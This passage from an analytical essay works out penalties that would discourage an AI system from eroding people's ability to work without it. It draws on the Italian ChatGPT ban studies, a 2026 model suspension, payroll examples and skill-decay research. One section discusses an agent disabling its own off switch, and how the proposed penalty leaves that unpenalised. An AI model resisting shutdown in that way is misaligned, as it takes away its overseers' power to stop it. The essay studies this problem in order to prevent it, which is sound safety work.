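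A longer study found the opposite for beginners. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Output, measured as new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the other two countries. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, with no significant change among the others. Users also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that drop is weaker.

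The disagreement is more likely to come from the choice of users, comparison countries and measures of output than from beginners coping for a few days and struggling later. Bonabi and colleagues obtained similar results when they looked only at the first week of the ban, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Because the results conflict, the ban does not provide a reliable figure for how much programmers depended on ChatGPT.

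The ban was also incomplete. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Many employers forbid these tools, so people may have used them mainly on their own devices. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, remained available throughout.

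Bonabi and colleagues tested whether programmers switched to Copilot by comparing projects in languages it fully supported with projects in other languages. If many programmers had switched, output should have fallen less in the fully supported languages. Output fell by 5.2% in those languages and by 8.5% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that there was no substantial switching, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount of it.

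All three studies compare programmers who had just lost ChatGPT with programmers who still had it, so they compare the withdrawn world with the in-use world. The 6.4% fall therefore includes both the loss of ChatGPT's help and any loss of skill. Most of the fall probably came from losing the help, since ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began. The newest users' output was still 8.5% below expected in the four weeks after the ban, but they could use ChatGPT again by then, so this doesn't show lost fallback capacity either.

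### Outages and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Oh and colleagues cite news coverage of workers who struggled to carry on, but no measurement of how much less work they did. Such a failure can make an AI assistant and its substitutes unavailable at the same time, so an organisation that has contracts with two AI companies may still need people who can work without either.

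A government can also withdraw a model with almost no warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block access for foreign nationals, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of the safeguards that limit the model's use in cybersecurity. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time. The government then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

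The order applied to some users of Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies find every internal tool that called the suspended models and consider disabling it or sending its requests elsewhere. It also suggested checking "fallback behavior", here meaning what the software does when a model is missing. A company could have followed that advice and switched to another model without its staff doing any more of the work themselves.

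Neither National Law Review nor The Tech Portal reports how the suspension affected users' output or how many users switched models. Even good figures would show little about lost skills, because the model had been available for only three days. People who struggled without it might have lost their skills over years of using earlier models, most of which were still available.

These cases make the withdrawal of a single product, at short notice and with substitutes available, a realistic scenario for an office's contingency plan. The measured loss in that scenario will often be close to 0, however much the staff have forgotten. The withdrawal of all AI has no large-scale precedent, and the nearest example is ten volunteers who spent four days without language models. Total withdrawal is still the relevant scenario for judging whether a country could get by after shutting down a whole class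 of dangerous systems. An organisation can calculate the loss in both scenarios, as long as it doesn't treat a small loss in the first as evidence that it could cope with the second.

Researchers could better estimate lost fallback capacity during a future ban or outage by comparing people who had relied on AI with people who never had, while both groups were working without it. GitHub's public records don't show who used ChatGPT, and people who choose to avoid AI may differ from those who use it. An employer could avoid both problems by introducing an assistant to its teams in random order. If the assistant failed before the last teams received it, their results during the outage would show what the other teams might have achieved if they had never had it.

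## Computing the penalties over the withdrawn world

The payroll office's loss of 0.36 covers one goal on one date. An impact penalty has to cover many goals and be computed at every step, so that designers can subtract it from the AI's reward while the AI is running. Such a penalty can be built from published parts, although no published experiment appears to have tested the combination.

### Building the penalty

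The designer first adds people's skills, institutional knowledge and equipment to the state. For the payroll office, one number may be enough, such as the clerks' chance of closing a month correctly without the AI. The designer also needs a rule for how that number changes. Suppose it falls by 0.03 in each month the AI does the work and rises by 0.03, up to a ceiling of 0.90, in each month the clerks do it. At these invented rates, twelve months of the AI doing the work would lower the chance from 0.90 to 0.54.

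The designer then simulates the withdrawal. Heitzig and Potham propose that a robot should expect to break down, and they suggest modeling this with a wrapper, an extra layer around the model of the world that adds the possibility of the robot doing nothing from some step on. To measure fallback capacity, the designer would trigger the withdrawal at the step under evaluation, not at random, and look only at what follows.

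Unaided attainability, A(s; g), is then the chance, discounted for delay, that people reach goal g from state s while the listed AIs stay idle:

A(s; g) = 1 if s is in g

A(s; g) = γₕ · E[A(s′; g)] if s is not in g and there is still time to reach it

A(s; g) = 0 if time has run out

This is Heitzig and Potham's attainability with the no-op in place of the robot's policy and an added deadline. Without the deadline, clerks who finished March's payroll in June would count as successful, even though they paid everyone late.

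The last step compares the actual state s with the baseline state b, which here is the state of the never-deployed world on the same date:

d_W(s; b) = Σ w_g · max(A(b; g) − A(s; g), 0)

Each goal has a weight w_g, and the weights sum to 1. The AI's total reward at each step is r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d_W(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁), as in any other impact penalty. The AI keeps working throughout, because its withdrawal happens only in the calculation.

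The formula fits the general pattern Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s)), which Krakovna and colleagues use for both relative reachability and attainable utility. Here x is any source of value, wₓ is its weight, and f determines which differences count. The withdrawn-world penalty changes only whose ability V measures and under what conditions.

### Goals as states and goals as rewards

In the relative-reachability version, every goal is a single state and all states have equal weight:

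d_WRR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(A(b; x) − A(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x. For each x, the original measure uses how easily the agent could reach it with the best possible policy, while this one uses how easily people would reach it without the agent.

Equal weights make the result depend on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose the payroll model has two outcomes, a correct month and a faulty one. After a year of delegation, the clerks' chance of a correct month has fallen by 0.36, but they can still produce a faulty month whenever they like, so the average fall is 0.18. If the designer splits "faulty" into nine kinds, each of which the clerks could produce at will, the average fall is 0.036, even though the clerks have lost just as much.

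The attainable-utility version replaces states with reward functions:

d_WAU(s; b) = Σ wᵢ · max(Uᵢ(b) − Uᵢ(s), 0)

Here Uᵢ(s) is the discounted reward that people would collect under the i-th reward function, starting from s, with the AI idle. This version suits goals that people pursue repeatedly. For example, the AI might be withdrawn for three months, with a reward of 1 for each correct payroll and no discount for delay. The clerks relearn a little each month, so their chances of a correct payroll are 0.54, 0.57 and 0.60, and they can expect 1.71 in total. In the never-deployed world they could expect 2.70, so the loss is 0.99 correct payrolls.

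The answer changes if the single goal is to get all three months right. The chance of doing so is 0.18 after the year of delegation and 0.73 in the never-deployed world, a loss of about 0.54. An office that can correct one month's mistakes in the next should probably use the reward version. For an office that would lose a contract over a single faulty payroll, the all-or-nothing goal is closer to what matters.

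### Counting only decreases

Both versions ignore increases in what people can do alone. An AI tutor that raised the clerks' unaided chance from 0.90 to 0.95 would receive no penalty. An absolute-value measure would penalise it as much as an AI that lowered the chance to 0.85. The penalty is meant to protect people's abilities, so it should not discourage the tutor.

The formula applies the maximum to each goal before summing over the goals. If it summed first, the clerks' improvement at writing reports could cancel their decline at payroll. Krakovna and colleagues find the same fault in penalising a fall in empowerment. In their conveyor-belt restaurant example, an agent could replace the sushi with a vase and leave total empowerment unchanged, although an option would be gone.

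Turner and colleagues relied on the absolute value to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, so dropping it removes that protection. Restoring it in the withdrawn-world penalty would not bring the protection back, because the calculation assumes that the AI stops on the chosen date. The penalty is therefore the same whether or not the AI has disabled its switch. Adding "the AI is off" to the list of goals would not help, because the calculation already assumes that people attain it.

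A designer who wants both protections therefore needs two terms, one for people's abilities without the AI and one for the AI's own. The second term also has to account for effects beyond the next step. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent is shut down unless it disables the off switch within two steps, and an auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With their default discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. Comparing single actions gives a penalty of 1. Simulating continued inaction includes the shutdown and raises the penalty to about 250.

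### One year of payroll under different baselines

Using the rule for the clerks' skills, we can exactly compare three ways to count the loss over the same year. The loss of 0.36 at the end of the year measures how much worse the clerks would do in an outage on that date than if the office had never had the AI.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each delegated month with the same month done by the clerks. In January the clerks fall to 0.87 instead of staying at 0.90, a penalty of 0.03. In February they fall to 0.84, but a month of practice would have brought them back to 0.90, so the penalty is 0.06. The penalty stays at 0.06 a month for the rest of the year, so the total is 0.03 + 11 × 0.06 = 0.69.

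Of that total, 0.36 is skill the clerks lost and 0.33 is recovery they missed. Each monthly penalty correctly describes what was at stake in that month's decision, but the sum doesn't measure how much skill the office has lost. The practice missed in March and the practice missed in April could have repaired some of the same damage, so the total counts that damage twice. After thirty delegated months the clerks would have lost all of their original 0.90, but the stepwise penalties would add up to 1.77.

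The remaining method penalizes the AI every month for the full gap between the clerks' capacity and what it would have been had the AI never been deployed. The penalties are 0.03 in January, 0.06 in February and so on up to 0.36 in December. Their total, 2.34, measures exposure over the year. Dividing it by twelve gives 0.195, the expected loss if the AI is equally likely to be withdrawn at the end of any of the twelve months.

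The future-task method offers a precedent for weighting the monthly charges. Krakovna and colleagues treat the factor 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at a given step. An office that expects a 1% chance of withdrawal each month could multiply each charge by 0.01. The year's total would then be about 0.023, roughly the loss the office should expect from withdrawals during that year.

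The methods also differ in how much credit they give for practice.

| Who does the payroll | Loss at year's end | Sum of stepwise penalties | Sum of monthly charges against the never-deployed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI every month | 0.36 | 0.69 | 2.34 |
| Clerks every fourth month, AI otherwise | 0.18 | 0.51 | 1.44 |
| AI and clerks in alternate months | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Having the clerks do the work every fourth month halves the loss at the end of the year but reduces the stepwise total by only about a quarter. Under the stepwise baseline, a month of practice removes only that month's penalty, provided the clerks still have skill to recover. Under the monthly charge, it lowers the charge for that month and every later one. If the clerks take over in April, each charge from April to December falls by 0.06, a total reduction of 0.54, compared with 0.06 if they take over in December.

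The monthly penalty weighted by the chance of withdrawal seems the best of these for influencing the AI throughout the year. It rewards the AI for handing work back, which is a desirable form of offsetting here. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues also recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode.

Chance events complicate any comparison with a world that never existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the senior clerk leaves during the year for reasons unrelated to the AI, which would lower the clerks' chance by 0.20 in either world. The average for the never-deployed world is then 0.88. If the clerk leaves, the clerks' chance in the actual office is 0.34. The loss is 0.54 when measured against that average, but 0.36 when measured against a never-deployed office that lost the same clerk.

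Krakovna and colleagues favour the matched comparison, in which the same random events happen in both worlds, but they do not know how to apply it outside a simulation. A company that compares randomly chosen offices with and without AI can estimate the average loss across offices, but not how much of one office's decline came from the AI rather than bad luck.

### Why inaction rollouts miss a habit

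Inaction rollouts work well for delayed effects, such as a dropped vase breaking, but they understate a loss of skill. This is because the simulated clerks do the payroll while the simulated AI is idle, and they recover their skill through practice.

Krakovna and colleagues' rollout formula takes a weighted average over all future steps, giving the step k months ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. After one delegated month the clerks are at 0.87 instead of 0.90, but in the rollout they are back at 0.90 a month later. With γ at 0.9, the January penalty shrinks from 0.03 to 0.003, and the year's total from 0.69 to 0.31. With γ at 0.99, the total is only 0.04. A designer who gives more weight to the distant future thus gets a smaller penalty, because more of the weight falls on months after the clerks have recovered.

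Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, the ninth in their experiments. If the payroll designer compared the rollouts nine months after each decision, the AI would receive no penalty for the first nine months of delegation, because the clerks could always recover within that time. The total penalty for the year would be 0.15.

The office could carry out the simulated recovery, but it plans to have the AI do payroll in February and March too. Each month's rollout is based on the false assumption that this is the last month of delegation.

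Lindner and colleagues argue for other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy, because an agent that jumps has to be able to plan its landing. Their suggestion also helps here. If the rollout from the actual state assumes that the AI keeps doing the payroll, while the baseline rollout keeps it idle, the gap between the two grows every month. With γ at 0.9, the January penalty is then 0.29, about a hundred times the figure from the inaction rollout. This would be a reasonable penalty for the decision to adopt the AI, but far too high as a monthly one, because February's penalty would count most of the same future loss again.

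### How large the penalty should be

Suppose that having the AI do the payroll for a year is worth 1 to the office, in units of the task reward, and that the penalty applies to the loss at the end of the year. Delegation then yields 1 − 0.36β, which is positive as long as β is below about 2.8. The break-even point is 1.45 if the designer sums the stepwise penalties, and 0.43 with the unweighted monthly charges. A value of β therefore means little without the method of counting. Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight generally also has to convert units, since there is no natural way to compare a penalty measured in probabilities with a reward measured in, say, money saved.

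Dividing the loss by the baseline level, as Turner and colleagues do for the agent's own abilities, makes the weight easier to interpret. The payroll loss becomes 0.36/0.90, or 0.40. At a weight of 1, the complete loss of unaided payroll skill would cancel the value of the year's work, so the break-even weight for a loss of 0.40 is 2.5.

These thresholds assume that the AI does all of the work or none of it. If it can return some months of work to the clerks, its behaviour changes at a lower β. Suppose each month of AI work is worth 1/12. Returning one month gives up 0.083 and, if the clerks still have skill to recover, reduces the final loss by 0.06, so the AI does better by returning it once β exceeds 1.39. Below that value, the AI does all twelve months and the loss is 0.36. If β is higher, the AI and the clerks do six months each and the loss is 0.

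No value of β reliably produces a schedule between the two extremes. An office willing to accept a loss of 0.12 would do best with eight months of AI work followed by four months of practice, but the AI is indifferent among all these schedules when β is exactly 1.39 and prefers one of the extremes at any other value. Lindner and colleagues describe the weight as a Lagrange multiplier, meaning the value at which a penalised agent makes the same choice as an agent under a fixed limit. That value exists in this example, but it doesn't determine which schedule the AI chooses. The office would do better to require directly that the loss not exceed 0.12. With a more realistic learning curve, in which each further month of practice helps less, intermediate values of β could produce intermediate schedules.

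In their future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β at which the agent still completed its task. This rule works when there is a harmless route to the goal, such as a path around the vase. The payroll AI has no such route, because it earns its reward by doing the work that keeps the clerks in practice. The highest β at which it still does every month's payroll is just below 1.39, and at that value it preserves nothing. For the rule to help, the AI would need another way of working that protects skills while giving up little reward, such as letting the clerks make a first attempt before it checks their results.

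### Choosing goals and weights

The tasks that people have delegated are a better starting point for choosing goals than random reward functions, even though random ones worked in Turner and colleagues' grids. They explain that success by correlation, because breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, and damage to a factory's equipment affects many kinds of production. Human skills are probably less connected. Clerks who forget the rules for overtime can still drive, cook and answer the phone, so a handful of random goals would probably miss what they lost.

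A long list of goals can dilute the loss. If payroll is one of ten equally weighted goals and the other nine are unaffected, the penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.036, and β has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. Heitzig and Potham warn of a related distortion in their measure when some goals appear in many more variations than others. Someone could also shrink the penalty deliberately by adding goals that the AI doesn't affect.

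Unequal weights can correct for dilution. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback. For fallback capacity, this would mean asking people how bad it would be to fail at each task during a withdrawal. Staff may find this hard to judge for tasks they have not done themselves in years.

The future-task paper argues that simple goals are enough, because an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases also preserves any task that needs both. For people, the combination has to be a separate goal. The clerks may be able to close the payroll or file the quarterly taxes by Friday, but not both. When an AI that handled both is withdrawn, the clerks have to take over both jobs on the same day, so testing each task alone would overstate what the office can do.

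The description of skills should also stay fairly coarse. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on work by Armstrong and Levinstein, caution against giving an agent overly detailed features of the world, since it may base decisions on irrelevant differences. The description should include whether the clerks can handle a mid-month departure, but probably not which paragraph of the tax code each clerk remembers.

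### Predicting what the clerks would do

The penalty depends on a model of how people pursue a goal without AI. Heitzig and Potham sketch one in which a person acts out of habit with some probability. Otherwise, they pick each option with a probability proportional to exp(ρ · value), where ρ measures how reliably they choose well. When ρ is 0 they choose at random, and when ρ is large they nearly always choose the best option.

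If a clerk has eight ways to enter the night shift's overtime, and the right one has a value of 1 and the others 0, the chance of choosing correctly is exp(ρ)/(exp(ρ) + 7). A chance of 0.90 corresponds to a ρ of 4.1, and 0.54 to 2.1. The model would then represent the year of delegation as a fall in ρ.

Habit could explain the same result. Suppose the clerk's ρ is still 4.1, but 40% of the time the clerk waits for the AI out of habit and misses the deadline. The chance of success is 0.60 × 0.90, which is again 0.54. An easier task would distinguish the two explanations. If there are only two ways to enter the overtime, a clerk with the lower ρ gets it right 89% of the time, while a clerk with the habit gets it right 59% of the time.

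A single test score is therefore not enough to fit the model, even if it is perfectly accurate. To predict performance on untested goals, a designer needs results from tasks of different difficulty. The experiments on fractions and reading suggest that both kinds of loss can occur, since some participants gave wrong answers and others skipped problems.

Heitzig and Potham worry that flaws in how such models are trained could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. In the payroll office, if the model overestimates how well the clerks cope alone, the penalty will be too small.

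### From small grids to real offices

The payroll example is easy to compute because the clerks' skill takes only 31 values, from 0 to 0.90 in steps of 0.03. An office with twenty separate skills at ten levels each has 10²⁰ combinations, too many to compute relative reachability exactly. A penalty with thirty chosen goals needs only thirty value functions, but each has to cover a vast number of states, so the designer has to approximate them.

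Krakovna and colleagues tested such an approximation for the future-task method, using a small neural network that estimates how easily an agent can get from one state to another. In two of their grids, an agent collected coins among boxes that it could push into places where they could not be retrieved. The exact method ran out of memory on a grid with three coins and three boxes.

| Average side effects per episode | No penalty | Exact method | Neural network |
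|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box that can get stuck in a corner | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two coins, two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three coins, three boxes | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 |

The approximation removed between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the side effects and was least effective on the largest grid. Lindner and colleagues mention later work that extended attainable utility preservation to more complex environments. Heitzig and Potham leave methods for estimating their measure at scale to a companion paper.

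The grid experiments support the reasoning about incentives, such as the finding that a starting-state baseline leads to interference. They provide little evidence of how accurately anyone could estimate a penalty on lost skills, because any people in them don't learn or forget. The experimenters also either knew exactly what a no-op would do or could let the agent try one any number of times. In the future-task experiments, the agent learned the effects of inaction from its own no-ops and assumed that nothing would change in any state where it had not yet tried one. A payroll AI that never pauses would have no such experience, and assuming that nothing would change would not help it estimate how well the clerks would manage without it.

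An office could instead measure the loss directly, by having clerks process old payroll records with the AI off and comparing their results with those of clerks who never had it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.90 to 0.54 at the usual 5% significance level, the office would need about 20 test payrolls in each group. Detecting the first month's drop, from 0.90 to 0.87, would take about 1,800 in each group. Few offices could run that many tests, so most would have to measure the loss once or twice a year and use a model of skill decline to divide it among the months.

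## Relearning costs and irreversibility

Suppose two payroll offices each have a 0.54 chance of closing a month correctly without AI. In one, the experienced clerks are out of practice and could bring the office back to 0.90 within six months. In the other, the experienced clerks have left, their successors know the work less well, and getting back to 0.90 would take years. Both offices get the same score on a test with the AI off, so a penalty based on that score treats the two losses as equal. To tell them apart, the designer has to include the relearning cost, which is the time, money and teachers needed to restore a lost capacity.

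### Discounting as a price on delay

Relative reachability already discounts states that take longer to reach, counting a state N steps away as γᵣᴺ. Consider three hypothetical teams that have just lost their AI and face a task that takes one week. The first team can start at once. The second must retrain for 26 weeks and finishes after 27. The third has no experts left, needs four years to rebuild the skill, and finishes after 209 weeks. The table shows the reachability of the finished task, using weekly steps, and whether each team meets a four-week deadline.

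| Team | Weeks to finish | γᵣ = 0.98 | γᵣ = 0.999 | γᵣ = 1 | Four-week deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Must retrain | 27 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| Must rebuild without experts | 209 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

With γᵣ at 0.98, an AI that turned the ready team into one that must retrain would incur a penalty of 0.40 on this goal. The penalty would be 0.03 at 0.999 and zero at 1, although the harm to the team is the same in each case. The designer's choice of γᵣ therefore determines how heavily the AI is penalized for making the team retrain.

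Krakovna and colleagues found that undiscounted relative reachability with an inaction baseline was among the best performers across their simulated grids. Taking the vase off the conveyor belt is reversible, so the undiscounted measure doesn't penalise it, and the agent has no penalty to offset by putting the vase back. For skills, ignoring reversible changes is a serious fault. People could eventually relearn almost anything they once knew, so an AI would incur no penalty even if an office needed four years to recover the skills it had lost.

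A low discount factor has a different fault. At 0.98, a team that needs four years to rebuild has a reachability of 0.015, and a team that needs eight years has 0.0002. Once the delay reaches a few years, the AI loses almost nothing more by doubling it. At 0.999, the two figures are 0.81 and 0.66, so the longer delay still matters, but half a year of retraining hardly matters.

Designers may find it easier to choose the delay that halves the value of reaching a goal than to choose a discount factor directly. With weekly steps, that delay is 34 weeks for a factor of 0.98 and more than 13 years for 0.999. Designers also have to state the length of a step. Krakovna and colleagues used 0.99 in their discounted tests, where a step was one move on a grid. In a model of an office with that factor, a goal that takes six months to reach would have a reachability of 0.94 with monthly steps and about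 0.77 with weekly ones.

The discount factor can also represent the risk that it becomes too late to finish the task. If that risk is a fixed 1 − γᵣ each week, a task that takes N weeks has a γᵣᴺ chance of being finished in time, which is the formula for reachability. A γᵣ of 0.98 corresponds to an average of 50 weeks before it is too late, and 0.999 to an average of 19 years. Few emergencies allow that long, and an average of four weeks would require a γᵣ of 0.75. The team that must retrain would then have a reachability of 0.0004.

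In an emergency, a fixed deadline works better than any discount if people know the date by which they need a result. With a γᵣ of 0.999, the team that must retrain scores 0.97, although it would miss a four-week deadline by 23 weeks. However, under a four-week deadline, a team that needs five weeks and a team that needs four years both score 0, so an AI that had already pushed a team past the deadline would have no reason to avoid delaying it further.

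Using several deadlines corrects this. If the goals are to finish within four weeks, one year and five years, the ready team meets all three, the team that must retrain meets two and the team without experts meets one. With equal weights, they score 1, 0.67 and 0.33. An organisation that worries mainly about short outages can give most of the weight to the four-week goal, and a government that might permanently shut down a class of AI can give more to the one-year and five-year goals.

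Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted reachability accounts for time but leaves out reward costs, so a state one step away counts as close even if taking that step would be very expensive. They suggest adding a term for such costs. Without it, an office that could replace its clerks within a week, but only by paying contractors ten times the normal wage, would look almost as well prepared as one with skilled clerks.

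### Forgetting and relearning in individuals

How long retraining takes depends on how much of the old skill remains. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a founder of experimental psychology, measured this in 1885 by timing how fast he could relearn lists of nonsense syllables. The measure is called savings, and *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives it as

savings = (L − Lₜ)/L

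L is the time a person first took to learn a task, and Lₜ is the time they need to relearn it after a gap of length t. Savings are 1 if the person has forgotten nothing and 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did. If clerks originally needed 65 weeks to learn payroll and their savings are 0.6, they need 26 weeks to retrain, like the second team above. A newcomer needs the full 65 weeks and a teacher. With γᵣ at 0.98 and one week for the task itself, reachability is 0.58 for a former clerk and 0.26 for a newcomer, even if both would do equally badly on the day the AI stopped.

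Ebbinghaus tested only himself, and *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* notes that testing one person can't show whether his memory was typical. Later research supports the basic effect. According to the review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, failing to recall something at a given moment is poor evidence of permanent loss, and people relearn old material faster than they first learned it. But faster relearning may not extend to every part of a skill. *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects on explicit and implicit learning processes* found that when people adapt their movements to a distortion a second time, they relearn their deliberate strategy faster, but their automatic adjustment is weaker than it was the first time.

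Researchers know more about forgetting than about relearning. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and tested them again. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the break did about as well as someone at the 17th percentile of the newly trained group.

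| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

These figures don't show a smooth decline, probably because the studies of short and long gaps used different tasks. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year. The paper's abstract gives a slightly larger loss of 1.4 for gaps of more than a year. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

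The largest analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), does find a steady decline. It drew on 457 reports and estimated that, without use, accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations per month and speed by 0.06. At those rates, people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, used nearly the same set of results and estimated that the whole gain disappears in one to two and a half years. Tatel also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying.

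Neither analysis applies easily to payroll, because both cover skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube. Tatel's definition also excludes reciting the steps of a procedure. Payroll is mostly mental work in which accuracy matters more than speed. In the 1998 review, Arthur and colleagues found larger losses for mental tasks than for physical ones (1.15 against 0.75) and for accuracy than for speed (1.00 against 0.32), so payroll clerks might forget faster than the two analyses suggest.

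However, most of the research concerns people who had only just learned a task. About 88% of the results in the 1998 review came from laboratories, where training is usually short. People who keep practising long after they first get a task right tend to retain it better. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment with a tracking task in which rehearsal helped people who had trained for five or eight days but made no difference to those who had trained for ten. A clerk with fifteen years' experience may therefore keep the skill much longer than a laboratory volunteer. The Polish colonoscopy result, if it reflects a real loss of skill, would be a reason not to rely on this.

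One experiment measured loss and relearning in the same people. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025) trained 81 students on a computer simulation of an oil-rig rescue. The students played it alone and in teams of three. They trained for five hours over two days, then returned for a two-hour session after an average break of 73 days.

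| Average score | Before training | After five hours' training | First attempt on return | End of return session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 4 | 141 | 86 | 162 |
| Teams | 7 | 279 | 211 | 299 |

Individuals had lost 40% of their training gains and teams 25%, but both ended the return session above their previous best. They needed at most two hours to regain a level that had originally taken five, so their savings were at least 0.6. Such a skill would count as fully preserved if people had four weeks to recover it, but not if they had to perform on the first morning of an outage.

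The experiment also showed how quickly relearning can distort a test. Teams whose members had each just played one ten-minute mission alone scored 35 points below their earlier level, while teams that went straight into a team mission scored 93 points below it. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only 27 teams. *Procedural skill retention and decay* likewise warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. If an office lets its clerks warm up before testing them without the AI, it will underestimate how badly the first hours of a real outage would go.

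The students had an advantage because nothing else had changed. The simulation worked as before, instructions stayed on a second screen throughout, and their teammates came back. A real office, by contrast, may lose some of its members permanently. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier research by Cooke and colleagues (2013), which found that a decline in team performance was due more to how members worked together than to their individual skill.

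### Forgetting in organisations

Economists have estimated how fast whole organisations forget by studying manufacturers. Factories usually need less labour per unit as they gain experience, and the traditional learning curve measures experience by everything a factory has ever made. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed experience to fade:

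experience this month = retained share × experience last month + this month's output

They applied this to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War, and estimated a retained share of 0.75 per month. At that rate, a yard that stopped production would have 3.2% of its experience left after a year. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) did a similar analysis of Lockheed's production of the TriStar airliner and estimated a monthly retained share of 0.96, which leaves 61% after a year. He considered staff turnover a likely reason for the loss.

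A shipyard with 3.2% of its experience left is still far more than 3.2% as productive as it was. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per unit by 20%, a common rule of thumb. The shipyard has lost about five doublings, so it needs about three times as much labour per ship. The aircraft factory, with 61% of its experience left, needs about 17% more labour per plane.

The shipyard estimate probably overstates how fast the yards forgot. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better data on the same programme and found much slower forgetting. Both industries also had unusually large swings in production and staffing. The estimates support the general point that organisational experience fades without production, but they don't show how quickly it would fade in an accounts department.

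For any retained share below 1, the formula implies that if output is steady, experience settles at output divided by the share lost each month, so it is proportional to the amount of work people do. If an office delegates three-quarters of its work, and its staff learn nothing from the delegated work, their experience eventually falls to a quarter of its former level. A high retained share only slows this decline. Under the same rule of thumb, a quarter of the experience means two lost doublings, so each task would take 56% more labour if the AI were withdrawn.

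### Rebuilding after the experts have gone

When an organisation stops a kind of work altogether, people who later try to resume it may find that the records leave out something essential. A government plant in Tennessee made Fogbank, a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads, until 1989. The United States needed more when it began refurbishing one type of these warheads in 2000. The Government Accountability Office (2009), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency built a new plant and spent $69 million overcoming production problems, which delayed the first refurbished warheads by about a year.

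In *Fogbank* (2009), the Los Alamos weapons laboratory explained part of the difficulty. The new plant purified one of the ingredients more thoroughly than the old plant had, removing an impurity that the finished material needed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even their complete instructions, or long interviews with all of them, might have missed it. Some of the old plant's capacity lay in its ingredients and equipment rather than in what its workers knew.

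*Learning from Experience*, a study by the American research institute RAND (2011), describes a comparable problem with Britain's Astute-class submarines. Britain had gone years without designing a new submarine, and in that time the shipyard lost many of its designers and experienced workers, while the Ministry of Defence cut its technical staff. The Astute programme ran into severe delays, and in 2003 the government brought in experts from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. The first boat entered service in 2010, about five years late. Lost skill explains only part of the delay, since the programme also adopted new design software and a new division of responsibility between the ministry and its contractor.

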